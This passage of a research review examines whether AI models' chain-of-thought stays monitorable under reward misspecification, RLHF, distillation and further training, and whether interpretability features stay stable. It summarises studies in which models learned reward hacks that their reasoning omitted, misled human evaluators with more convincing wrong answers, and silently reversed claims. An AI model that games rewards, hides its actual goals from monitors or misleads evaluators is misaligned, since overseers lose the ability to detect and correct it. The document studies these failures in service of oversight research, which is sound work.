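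The first term also teaches the model to reason well, because it reinforces steps that lead to correct answers. A developer who removed it would lose much of the benefit of the training and still wouldn't stop generalisation, since the second term also changes parameters that the model uses for its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* introduces two mitigations and reports a Pareto improvement over regular training in monitorability and task performance, meaning that at least one improved and neither got worse. That is encouraging, because a method that only weakened the training might keep the reasoning monitorable but make the model worse at its task.

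### Rewards that contradict the task

In both mechanisms, training favours answers that look acceptable. A reward can also simply measure the wrong thing. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested what this does to reasoning by pairing a true reward with a misspecified one on three tasks:

- **Length.** The prompt sets a word limit, which only the longest tenth of the starting model's responses would exceed. The true reward is for staying within the limit and the misspecified one is for exceeding it.
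- **Judging.** The model divides a score between two responses, one labelled as Gemini's and one as Claude's, that people had rated equally good. The true reward favours an even split, and the misspecified one favours giving Gemini 0.9.
- **Coding.** The true reward is for passing all ten tests of a programming problem. The misspecified one is for passing at least one test and failing at least one, so a correct program earns nothing.

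The researchers used three open models: gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, and a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model from NVIDIA. For each task, they trained one copy of each model on the true reward and another on the misspecified reward, using the same prompts for both. They repeated every run with three random seeds. A stronger model then read the prompt, the stated task and the reasoning, and judged whether the reasoning showed the trained model pursuing a goal other than the stated task.

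The table shows averages over the three models. A hack is an answer that serves the misspecified reward rather than the true one. The intervention g-mean² is a version of OpenAI's monitorability score. It adjusts for hacks that would have occurred anyway and counts false alarms on both copies.

| Task | Hack rate, true reward | Hack rate, misspecified reward | Intervention g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
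| Length | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Judging | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Coding | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks, but its flags were still useful evidence. Its average g-mean² of 0.13 doesn't make it worse than guessing, even though a coin flip would get 0.25. Its errors were mostly missed hacks rather than false alarms, and g-mean² drops sharply when errors are so one-sided.

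The models' reasoning mostly kept to the stated task, while their answers were geared to earning the reward. On the length task, models planned how to stay within the limit and then wrote up to three times that much. On the judging task, their reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. A weaker monitor did worse than a stronger one on the other two tasks, but both did about equally badly on judging, where the reasoning contained little that even the stronger monitor could use.

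Neither spillover mechanism is needed to explain this. The rewards did not favour answers that looked acceptable, and they were no lower when the reasoning was candid. But a model also loses little by leaving the hack out of its reasoning, because it can exceed a word limit without writing down a plan to do so. In the toy model, $\varepsilon$ and $c$ are both close to zero, and the style of reasoning that was most common at the start, which for these models is discussing the prompt, tends to persist.

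The intervention score can also fall without a prompt that contradicts the reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the score fell from 0.31 to 0.15 for gpt-oss-20b and from 0.08 to 0.05 for Nemotron, but rose from 0.23 to 0.37 for gpt-oss-120b. gpt-oss-120b tended to list many topics to cover, which let the monitor predict a long answer.

### Was information lost, or did it never enter the reasoning?

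In most of the runs, the monitorability score stayed low while the hack rate rose. There was little or no hacking at the start for the reasoning to reveal, so the reasoning did not become less informative about the hacks, although the word "degrades" in the paper's title suggests that it did. The models learned to hack while their reasoning continued to describe the stated task. The copies trained on the true reward also reasoned about the stated task, but accurately. The same kind of text can therefore be faithful or misleading depending on which reward shaped the answers, which supports the claim that faithfulness depends on training.

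Coding is a partial exception. In some runs, the two gpt-oss models kept drafting the program in their reasoning, and the monitor could check the draft for errors. In others, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code" and lost information it had contained before. The score for gpt-oss-20b on this task was 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.27 across three seeds, so the outcome depended a lot on chance.

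Yan and Hewitt also show that the reasoning could contain evidence that the monitor missed. They gave the hacking models' reasoning to the original, untrained models and had those write the answers. On the length task, the untrained models then exceeded the limit 90% of the time on average. The reasoning contained no stated plan to break the limit, but it listed so many topics that a model following it would write too much. This is at least partly what Anwar and colleagues call an information gap, because the monitor predicted the output incorrectly.

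The untrained models hacked 82% of the time on the judging task because the reasoning often ended with the scores, which the models copied. A score of 0.9 for one response isn't suspicious by itself, since that response might be better. An auditor who compared a hundred transcripts would notice that the response labelled "Gemini" nearly always won, but the monitor judged one transcript at a time, so it couldn't detect this pattern.

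On coding, the untrained models hacked only 30% of the time when given the reasoning, while the models that had written it hacked 62% of the time. More of the hacking here seems to have arisen after the reasoning ended.

### Reward description training

If models mostly discuss what is in their prompts, a developer could describe the real reward there. Yan and Hewitt's *reward description training* does this, and it doesn't require anyone to know what is wrong with the reward.

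The first stage is an ordinary training run. Every ten steps, the developer samples responses to 50 held-out prompts and records their rewards. Afterwards, a language model reads responses to the five prompts whose rewards varied most and proposes eight descriptions of what the reward favours. The developer keeps the description that most increases the untrained model's reward when added to its prompt. In one such description, the reward favours "the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality".

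Training then starts again from the original model. Half of the responses to each prompt come from a version of the prompt that includes the description, and half from the plain prompt. The update treats all of them as responses to the plain prompt. Responses that state the described goal in their reasoning tend to get higher rewards, so the model learns to state it even when the description is absent. The second spillover mechanism helps here, because rewarding the answer also reinforces reasoning that states the goal. The plain half is needed to supply responses that don't mention the description. In early experiments, nearly all the reasoning mentioned it when it was in the prompt, so training could not favour the responses that did.

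The reward-intent g-mean² in the table measures how well a monitor can tell which of the two rewards a model was trained on, whether or not the answer is a hack.

| Task | Intervention g-mean², before → after | Reward-intent g-mean², before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.21 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.68 |
| Judging | 0.02 → 0.38 | 0.02 → 0.27 |
| Coding | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.82 |
| Average | 0.13 → 0.37 | 0.17 → 0.59 |

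The average gains are 24 and 42 percentage points, and the monitor went from catching 18% of hacks to 85%. The two metrics differ most on coding because they score failed hacks differently. If the model writes "We need to produce buggy solution" in its reasoning and the program fails every test, the attempt gets no reward and doesn't count as a hack. The intervention score then counts the monitor's warning as a false alarm, which seems too harsh.

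The false alarms on models trained with the true reward are a drawback. According to the generated description, the true reward on the judging task favours a tie "regardless of response quality". This is accurate but sounds like a flaw, and the monitor flagged models that had learned this behaviour. Some descriptions were wrong. Nemotron's true coding reward only checked whether programs passed the tests, but according to its description, a program had to match the evaluator's preferred implementation. Training on a description like that could teach a model to give a false account of its goal.

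The method also doesn't stop the hacking. The average hack rate fell only from 0.87 to 0.79, and most of that drop came from one model that largely failed to learn the length hack the second time. A developer who reads an accurate description of a faulty reward would do better to fix the reward. The training is more useful when a developer has too many rewards to check by hand, or can't write a better one.

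### What preference training rewards

RLHF is a separate case because it rewards approval. A test suite can give the wrong result for a program, but the accompanying explanation can't change that result, whereas a persuasive explanation can raise the ratings that people and reward models give. In an ordinary chat model, the reward model's input also includes the reasoning, so RLHF puts direct pressure on the reasoning.

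*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on human readers. One 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, while another wrote programs. The question-answering model was trained with one of two reward models, one based on judgements of such arguments and the other on general chat preferences. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. The last two columns show how often they accepted wrong outputs.

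| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. After RLHF, the evaluators still used the full three minutes for questions and spent slightly more time on programs than before, so they had not become lazier. The wrong outputs had become harder to catch. Before RLHF, a bad argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent, their invented evidence was more convincing and their fallacies were subtler. Wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, which made them harder to read, and they often passed every test the evaluators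 wrote.

When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when wrong. The problem therefore came from the imperfect reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. The study measured whether explanations were convincing and whether answers were correct. It shows that RLHF can make explanations more plausible without making them more accurate, but it did not test whether the explanations were faithful, meaning that they reflected how the model had chosen its answer.

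Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, came closer to testing faithfulness. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model a mathematics problem and its solution, and told it not to use the solution. In a second task, they told the model to choose "he" or "she" for a sentence that mentioned an occupation, without relying on stereotypes. They tested whether the model used the forbidden cue by replacing the solution with an unrelated one, or the occupation with a word like "person", and checking whether the answer changed.

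They first sampled 16 responses and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. This leaves the language model unchanged, so any difference comes from how the reward model scores responses. Accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 75.2% with a single response to 93.6%, while the share of responses that admitted using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The reward model gave higher scores to correct answers, but lower scores to responses that admitted breaking the instruction.

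Next they trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative to reinforcement learning that makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it did not mention the cue and the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only when the cue was present. With one reward model, the unfaithful share on the pronoun task rose from 13.7% to 20.8% when the model always chose its most likely next token, and from 14.1% to 25.0% when they took the majority answer of 16 samples. With another reward model, these shares fell to 13.2% and 9.8%. On the mathematics task, the share for majority answers rose from 27.2% to about 34% with both reward models. So preference training can make explanations less faithful, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on which responses the reward model scores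 highly.

Ferreira and colleagues also tried giving the reward model more information. If removing the cue changed the answer in the expected way, they added a statement to the response that the model had used the cue, and then had the reward model score it. On the pronoun task, this reduced the unfaithful share from 25.0% to 11.7% with the first reward model. On the mathematics task, it fell only from 33.9% to 32.5%. The method requires the developer to know which cue to remove, which is rarely possible outside an experiment.

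### Comparisons before and after preference training

A broader comparison is less discouraging. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) compared 34 pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. The researchers inserted a random word into a question and checked whether explanations mentioned the word more often when it had changed the answer. Tuning let users control the length of explanations, but did not clearly improve the tradeoff between mentioning words that mattered and leaving out words that didn't. The comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because instruction tuning usually combines several kinds of training.

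Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found an improvement. They tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question, for example about a patient whose record differs in one or two details. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

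If an observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the score is one third. Mayne and colleagues computed this score for the released checkpoints of Olmo 3, which went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The score rose over post-training in both the reasoning and non-reasoning versions, at both model sizes, and reached 34.3% in the largest reasoning model after extended reinforcement learning. The one stage that lowered it was a round of supervised fine-tuning that taught the model to answer without long reasoning.

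This is some of the best evidence against a general decline, though the researchers note that it comes from a single model family. Part of the rise might also come from more consistent answers, because no explanation can make a model predictable if it answers the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this inconsistency limited the maximum score to 77.8% for one model and 91.0% for another. Their tasks, such as predicting heart disease or income, also offered little incentive to misreport. Across 18 finished models, the average score was 42.8% on diabetes prediction but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved into the men when the researchers swapped the sexes.

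Siegel and colleagues caution that results on such tasks may not carry over to cases where a model has something to hide, as do Mayne and colleagues. Siegel and colleagues note that an accurate model on a common-sense task can usually give an explanation that is both convincing and true, so rewarding convincing explanations does no harm there. It does do harm in the pronoun and mathematics tasks, where the convincing explanation is no longer the true one.

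*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence from the same Olmo 3 family, though it uses "faithful" to mean true to a source text, not to the model's own reasoning. Models summarised pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which was true in one version and false or objectionable in the other. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the gap in accurate reporting between the two versions grew from 5.0 to 11.3 percentage points after DPO. The largest model in Tulu 3, an older family, silently reversed 6.2% of the claims in safety-related documents before DPO and 46.9% afterwards. Later reinforcement learning only partly undid such changes.

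In one model family, post-training made explanations better at predicting simple decisions, but DPO made the model more likely to change a claim without saying so. These findings are compatible because they concern different properties.

None of these studies compares a large reasoning model's private reasoning just before and just after RLHF, with the reward model reading only the final answer. This comparison would matter most for current systems. Wen and colleagues tested persuasion, Ferreira and colleagues tested small chat models whose reasoning was visible to the reward model, and the Olmo 3 results cover user-facing explanations. Someone could at least run the forbidden-cue tests on the Olmo 3 checkpoints from each stage.

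### Why the frontier runs could still look stable

Average monitorability stayed roughly level in OpenAI's two frontier runs, which seems to conflict with Yan and Hewitt's results. The most important difference is probably the quality of the rewards. Every reward in Yan and Hewitt's misspecified runs contradicted the task, whereas a company's rewards usually agree with the task and fail only in some environments. During most of a company's training, then, a model that reasons about the stated task is also describing what earns the reward. A few faulty environments could teach the model hacks that never appear in its reasoning, without noticeably changing its average monitorability.

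The runs also differed greatly in scale. Yan and Hewitt trained small add-on modules rather than the whole network, for between 120 and 800 steps. If each step used 16 prompts with eight responses each, the longest run had about 100,000 responses and at most 840 million tokens. Redwood Research's guess for one recent OpenAI model was ten trillion tokens. It isn't obvious whether a longer run would make the reasoning more or less candid. The reasoning would have more time to adapt to the reward, and it might become more candid if writing out a plan for a hack made the hack work better. But the effects of a weak penalty on candour would also have more time to accumulate.

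Finally, the tests looked for different things. In many of OpenAI's evaluations, the influence the monitor has to detect is in the prompt, such as a note about what a professor thinks. Yan and Hewitt point out that the reasoning often mentions such a note, so a monitor can succeed by matching the two. A preference for Gemini that comes from training appears nowhere in the prompt, so a model that mainly discusses its prompt has no cue to mention. OpenAI's suite also includes behaviour without such a cue, notably cheating on impossible programming tasks. But an agent generally has to work out how to subvert the tests, and is likely to do some of that in writing, whereas exceeding a word limit takes no such planning.

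The same model could therefore score well on OpenAI's suite and still leave hacks it learned from a bad reward out of its reasoning. OpenAI could check this directly by scoring the model's reasoning in an environment whose reward later proved faulty, using checkpoints from before and after the model learned the hack.

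## Does distillation pass on the link between reasoning and answer?

Many small reasoning models learned to reason by copying a larger one. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek applied no reinforcement learning to the small models it distilled from R1. Qwen3-8B also had no reinforcement learning stage and learned from a model with 235 billion parameters. A student's reasoning can read just like its teacher's, but the student's answer may not depend on its reasoning in the same way the teacher's does.

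### What the loss rewards

In the usual recipe, as *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes it, a teacher writes reasoning $z$ and an answer $o$ for each question $x$, and the developer keeps only the examples with correct answers. The student then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(z \mid x) - \log p(o \mid x, z)$$

The first term measures how well the student reproduces the reasoning $z$, and the second measures how well it predicts the answer $o$ that follows. If the student can predict $o$ from $x$ alone, the second term is small whether or not the student uses $z$.

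Suppose two students write identical reasoning, so the first term is the same for both, but one ignores the reasoning when it answers and the other uses it. Both get an easy question, the capital of Australia, and one that needs intermediate steps, 347 × 286. For the multiplication, their reasoning adds 69,400, 27,760 and 2,082. The student that ignores its reasoning gives the right answer a probability of 98% on the first question and 0.1% on the second, while the student that uses it gives the right answer 99.9% on both.

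| Question | Answer loss, ignoring $z$ | Answer loss, using $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | 0.020 nats | 0.001 nats |
| 347 × 286 | 6.908 nats | 0.001 nats |

On the easy question, using the reasoning lowers the loss by only 0.019 nats. If the reasoning is 200 tokens long and has a loss of 0.3 nats per token, it adds 60 nats, so nearly all of the loss comes from failing to match the teacher's wording. On the multiplication, using the reasoning lowers the loss by 6.9 nats, which is a strong incentive to use it.

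For students with unlimited computing power, the average saving would be the conditional mutual information $I(O;Z \mid X)$ in the teacher's data. Keeping only correct answers makes this zero when every question has a single right answer, because the question then determines the answer. In the multiplication example, using the reasoning still helps a real student because it can't compute the product without written steps. A student that had memorised the product, or learned to multiply without written steps, would predict the answer just as well if it ignored $z$.

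The loss therefore trains the student to depend on its own reasoning only to the extent that it can't answer without it. It doesn't directly copy the teacher's dependence on reasoning. We should expect the student's dependence to be weakest in capable students and on questions where the student already favours an answer.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, prove a related result about answering questions from documents. If each training question comes with only one document, a student that ignores the documents can match, on every training example, a student that reads them. The same proof works with reasoning in place of the document.

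### Early work on copied rationales

Researchers noticed this problem before reasoning models existed. In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained 3-billion-parameter students to write a short rationale and then an answer. To test whether the answer depended on the rationale, they replaced half of the rationale's tokens at random and had the student answer again. A student trained on human-written rationales lost only 1.1 points of accuracy on a commonsense test. That student was also slightly more accurate than the others, probably because it could exploit shortcuts from question to answer. Larger students were more accurate, but their rationales were worse guides to their answers, as the loss would lead us to expect.

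As a remedy, Wang and colleagues also had the teacher write rationales for wrong answers, and trained the student to give each wrong answer when given its rationale. The same question then has two answers, and the rationale helps the student determine which to give. If both answers are equally common, a student that uses only the question has an average answer loss of at least $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. However, a keyword marked the examples with wrong answers, so on yes-or-no questions a student could have flipped its answer when the keyword appeared, without using the rationale. Even so, the training made students more sensitive to damaged rationales in ordinary use.

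In other experiments, researchers damaged the rationales before training. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) scrambled the word order or masked some of the words, which did not always remove the gains in accuracy. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on a formal solver's steps. Models trained on steps from unrelated problems performed about as well as those trained on steps from the right problems. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), students trained on incorrect reasoning often answered well, but incorrect reasoning lowered accuracy in some settings. These experiments show that training text can be useful without being a sensible explanation, but the finished student may still depend on the text it writes, even if that text makes no sense to a reader.

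### Do distilled reasoning models use their reasoning?

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, tested R1, three models distilled from it, and QwQ-32B, which was trained mainly by reinforcement learning. They replaced parts of the reasoning with random content and checked whether accuracy fell. Separately, they kept the reasoning and added a remark to the prompt, such as "I think the answer is w", where w was wrong. Ideally, the answer depends on the reasoning but not on the remark. Each distilled model showed this pattern on three of six tasks, while R1 and QwQ-32B each showed it on five.

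Fu and colleagues conclude that distillation fails to fix the weak causal link between reasoning and answer, but their detailed results are more favorable to distillation. In eight of the nine tests the distills failed, the answer depended on the reasoning but also on the remark. If we count only whether the answer depended on the reasoning, the distills pass 17 of 18 tests, R1 six of six and QwQ-32B five of six. The remark's influence was also sometimes small. In the 32-billion-parameter distill, it caused on average 2.5% of the largest possible drop in accuracy, compared with 5.3% in an instruction-tuned model built on the same base.

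Reinforcement learning does not reliably strengthen the dependence either. When Fu and colleagues applied it to a 3-billion-parameter model, the number of tasks with the ideal pattern rose from one to four because the model got better at resisting the remark. The average effect of corrupting the reasoning fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7% of the maximum. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) likewise found no general increase in dependence after training on checked answers, and attributes this to models being able to solve many of the tasks without reasoning in text.

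Another experiment suggests that distilled models depend on their reasoning *more* than models trained by reinforcement learning. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers before and after reasoning on commonsense, law-school and science questions. The answer changed in 65% of cases for models distilled from R1, 24% for QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, which had reinforcement learning, and 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. The distilled models were usually much less certain before reasoning. They may not have known the answers, or they may have been bad at answering immediately because their training examples always put reasoning before the answer, but in either case they needed the written reasoning.

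In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a difference in the same direction between distilled students and their teacher, the full R1. Reasoning raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by about 10% for the students and about 5% for R1. R1 can do more without written reasoning, so it depends less on it.

But reasoning that affects an answer can still omit a cause of that answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also added a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. In two of the smaller distills, reasoning that never acknowledged using the note still moved the model towards the professor's answer. In QwQ-32B, the probability of that answer was high from the start and hardly moved, so the reasoning did little to produce the answer, even when it acknowledged the note's influence.

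The cleanest comparison would be to train one base model by distillation and by reinforcement learning on the same problems, then corrupt the reasoning of both resulting models. None of these studies did this. Fu and colleagues trained such a pair, but tested it by adding irrelevant numbers to mathematics problems rather than by changing the reasoning. The distilled model did better on the original problems and worse on the altered ones. This is evidence about robustness, but it doesn't show which model's answers depend more on its written reasoning.

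### Copied style, missing substance

The first term of the loss rewards a student for writing like its teacher, and students do pick up the style. *ReJump* (2025) maps a model's reasoning as a tree of steps and jumps between them. In most cases, the distilled models' reasoning was structured more like their teacher's than like their own base model's, with more checking and more overthinking. Some deeper habits transferred less well. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) measured how closely a model's behaviour tracks how hard people find problems. The average correlation was 0.64 for R1 and 0.53 for the base models, but only 0.34 for the distilled models.

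Distillation can make a student's reasoning much less accurate in areas where readers most want an explanation, such as medicine. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on medical reasoning written by a DeepSeek model. The student's accuracy, taking the majority answer of 64 samples, rose from 74.7% to 84.4%. A judge model checked each reasoning step for factual errors without seeing the other steps. The student's error rate rose from 30.6% to 50.3%, although the teacher's was only 17.3%. A clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing their source found the same ordering of error rates. Even on questions the student answered correctly both before and after distillation, the error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

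The student seems to have learned to write like an expert without learning the underlying facts. Its accuracy rose mainly because distillation made it more likely to give answers it was already sampling, often its second choice. Much weaker students can benefit more, and the same recipe reduced reasoning errors in Mistral-7B. Jiang and colleagues measured whether the reasoning steps were true, not whether the answers depended on them, so a student could score badly on this measure and still rely on every false step.

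Xu and colleagues tested dependence on evidence. Their students answered questions about scientific papers, and their method was on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own response and the teacher supplies the preferred distribution for each next token. They edited the fact in the paper that determined the answer and checked whether the student kept its old answer. Among questions that each model had originally answered correctly, the share with an unchanged answer was as follows:

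| Training | Kept the old answer |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 23.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's reasoning | 29.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 35.8% |

With on-policy distillation, accuracy on the original papers rose from 49.0% to 52.4%, so an ordinary benchmark would have shown only an improvement. But the share of the student's relevant claims that the paper supported fell from 69.8% to 57.0%.

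The effect was largest on questions where the base model strongly favoured the original answer without seeing the document. Xu and colleagues divided the questions into quarters by the strength of this preference. Distillation raised the share of unchanged answers by 5 percentage points in the lowest quarter and 20 points in the highest. The loss predicts this pattern, although the experiment edited the document rather than the reasoning. The pattern should carry over to written reasoning if students ignore documents and reasoning for the same reason, but that needs a separate test.

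### Habits inherited from the teacher

A student model could inherit the effects of accidental grading that the developer never discovered, as part of the inherited reasoning that Redwood Research worries about. Suppose graders taught a teacher model to mention an influence in 2% of its reasoning instead of 20%. A student that imitates the teacher perfectly will also mention it 2% of the time, even if no grader reads the student's reasoning. Checking the teacher's answers won't remove the problem, because an answer can be correct even when the reasoning omits the influence.

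*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) gives an example of a length penalty on a teacher harming its student. It compared two teachers with almost the same accuracy, 58.98% and 58.92%, one of which had also been trained with the penalty. Learning from that teacher lowered the student's accuracy from 58.96% to 56.88%. The paper suggests that the teacher could skip steps the student still needed. The experiment measured accuracy, not candour, so it supports only part of Redwood's worry. A direct test would distil two copies of the same teacher, one trained with a penalty on certain disclosures, and compare what their students reveal.

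The thyroid experiment may be an example. Qwen3-8B used the patient's sex without giving it as a reason, and it had learned its reasoning from a larger Qwen model. It might have learned this omission from the larger model or developed it during pretraining. Running the same test on the larger model would help show which.

Faithfulness is a relation between a text and the model that wrote it, so the same text can be more or less faithful when a student writes it than when its teacher does. A teacher might follow a hint and write a plausible argument that hides this. A student without access to the hint might learn to reach the answer through the argument, which would make the argument more faithful in the student than in the teacher. It is equally possible for a teacher to work through each step and for its student to recite the steps but answer from memory.

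Imitating readable text should help to keep reasoning legible, because the first term of the distillation loss penalizes a private code, unlike an outcome reward. If a student swaps the meanings of two phrases, it will write them where the teacher wouldn't, and its loss will rise. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, DeepSeek added fine-tuning on curated examples to the recipe for R1 partly because R1-Zero's reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read.

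The benefit depends on the reasoning text used for fine-tuning. A reader commenting on Redwood's review points out that fine-tuning on tidy reasoning might teach a model that its reasoning *should* look nice, even if the teacher was perfectly monitorable. The model might then avoid writing about misconduct it would otherwise have discussed openly.

### Attention maps and features

Developers can also distil attention by adding a loss that trains the student to match the teacher's attention weights. This loss acts directly on the weights, like the one Zhong and colleagues used to match human annotations. It could make the weights more faithful if the student learns to do the task the way the teacher does. But the surgeon classifiers had the same accuracy with very different attention, so a student could presumably match its teacher's attention weights while computing the answer differently.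 Researchers could test this by training students with and without the matching loss and masking the words that each attends to most.

Zhang and colleagues studied attention in R1 distills that had learned only from text. While the models wrote the answer, some heads in the middle layers attended to the reasoning roughly in order. The researchers then swapped in activations from a similar problem with a different answer. Swapping them at a single key word of the reasoning moved the model up to about halfway from one answer to the other. So information flows from the reasoning to the answer, at least in short, artificial comparison questions. But because the attention maps came only from the distilled models, they can't show whether distillation created these heads or the base models already had them.

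Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, used a *crosscoder* to compare R1 distills of three sizes with their base models. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for several models at once, so a feature can be shared or belong mainly to one model. Most features were shared, but some, including features for self-correction and for checking results, belonged mainly to the distills. Removing features active on words such as "Wait" made those words much less likely in the distills and had little effect in the base models. So these features affected how the distills reasoned, but the experiment didn't test whether they affected the final answers.

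Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, found no new features when they further distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter student from three teachers. The frequency of activation changed by less than 20% for more than 98% of the student's frequently used features. This is compatible with Baek and Tegmark's finding of new features, because the student had already been distilled from R1 and could have acquired its reasoning features then. Yu and colleagues also warn that a kind of sparsity penalty used in some older crosscoders can make shared features look specific to one model. Baek and Tegmark used that kind of penalty, so their count of new features may be too high.

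The features that did change followed the teacher closely in one of the three cases. A feature for "Wait" was active 35% less often after distillation, and it was 34% less active in the teacher than in the original student. The student came to reconsider about as often as the teacher. Neither crosscoder study tested whether the student's answers also came to depend on reconsidering as much as the teacher's do.

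## Do sparse features keep their meaning when a model is trained further?

An auditor may have a sparse autoencoder trained on last year's version of a model, with a label for each feature. If the developer has since trained the model further, the labels may no longer be right.

A dictionary of sparse features can go out of date when the model is trained further, whereas attention weights and written reasoning always come from the current model, even when they mislead. If a feature labelled "deception" then doesn't fire on a deceptive text, the model may no longer represent deception, or it may represent it along a different direction from the one in the dictionary. The feature may also have missed such texts from the start because of how the autoencoder learned it, in which case further training isn't the cause.

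### Distortions that were there from the start

The autoencoder's loss rises with the strength of every active feature, which favours merging concepts that occur together. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024), a study of features for the first letter of a word, called one result *feature absorption*. A feature for words beginning with S might fire on most such words but not on "short", because a separate feature for "short" also represents its first letter.

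Suppose a network represents "begins with S" along a direction $\mathbf{a}$ and "the word *short*" along a perpendicular direction $\mathbf{b}$, both of length 1. On the word "short", the activation is $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}$. A dictionary with one feature per concept needs both features at strength 1, so the sparsity term in the loss is $2\lambda$. If the feature for "short" instead points along $(\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b})/\sqrt{2}$, it can reconstruct the activation alone at strength $\sqrt{2}$, which reduces the sparsity term to about $1.41\lambda$. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the second dictionary has the lower loss. Merging features also helps in autoencoders that allow only a fixed number of active features, because it leaves room for another active feature.

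Common special cases are the most likely to get a feature of their own, so a "deception" feature could miss the most common kind of deception. Which cases a feature misses also depends on the autoencoder's training data and on chance. If an auditor trains one autoencoder on the old model and another on the new one, a feature can seem to change when only the cases it misses have changed.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) describes a control in which autoencoders were trained on untrained networks with random weights. Automated tests rated the features from these networks about as interpretable as features from trained ones. One likely reason is that a random network still carries information about which word it received, and a feature that fires on a single word is easy to describe. A readable feature may therefore reflect the text rather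 than anything the network learned. Such a feature would also look stable under further training, because the text stays the same.

Some researchers now doubt that a separate dictionary is always necessary. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that people can understand most individual neurons, contrary to the usual view that a neuron mixes unrelated concepts. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

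If this is right, ordinary training makes parts of a network readable by default, although nothing in the loss rewards that. Neurons are also part of the model itself, so they aren't subject to absorption and can't go out of date as a dictionary can. But their labels can go out of date, because a person or another model wrote each one after observing a single version of the neuron, and further training can change when that neuron fires or what later layers do with it. The 90% estimate describes one model at one time, so it is evidence about whether explanations are informative by default, not whether they stay informative under further training.

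### What reinforcement learning changes

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed features through reinforcement learning on mathematics. Separately trained autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so feature 4,974 in one is unrelated to feature 4,974 in another. To avoid this problem, they trained a single autoencoder with 12,288 features on pooled activations from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 12 later checkpoints, a method they call Fixed-SAE Track.

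About ten features accounted for most of the change in average activation. The ones that became stronger fired on arithmetic operators, the symbols around formulas, and breaks between paragraphs or reasoning steps. Features for connecting phrases and for the objects and units in a problem became weaker. The largest change at layer 27, near the output, was more than four times as big as the largest at layer 6.

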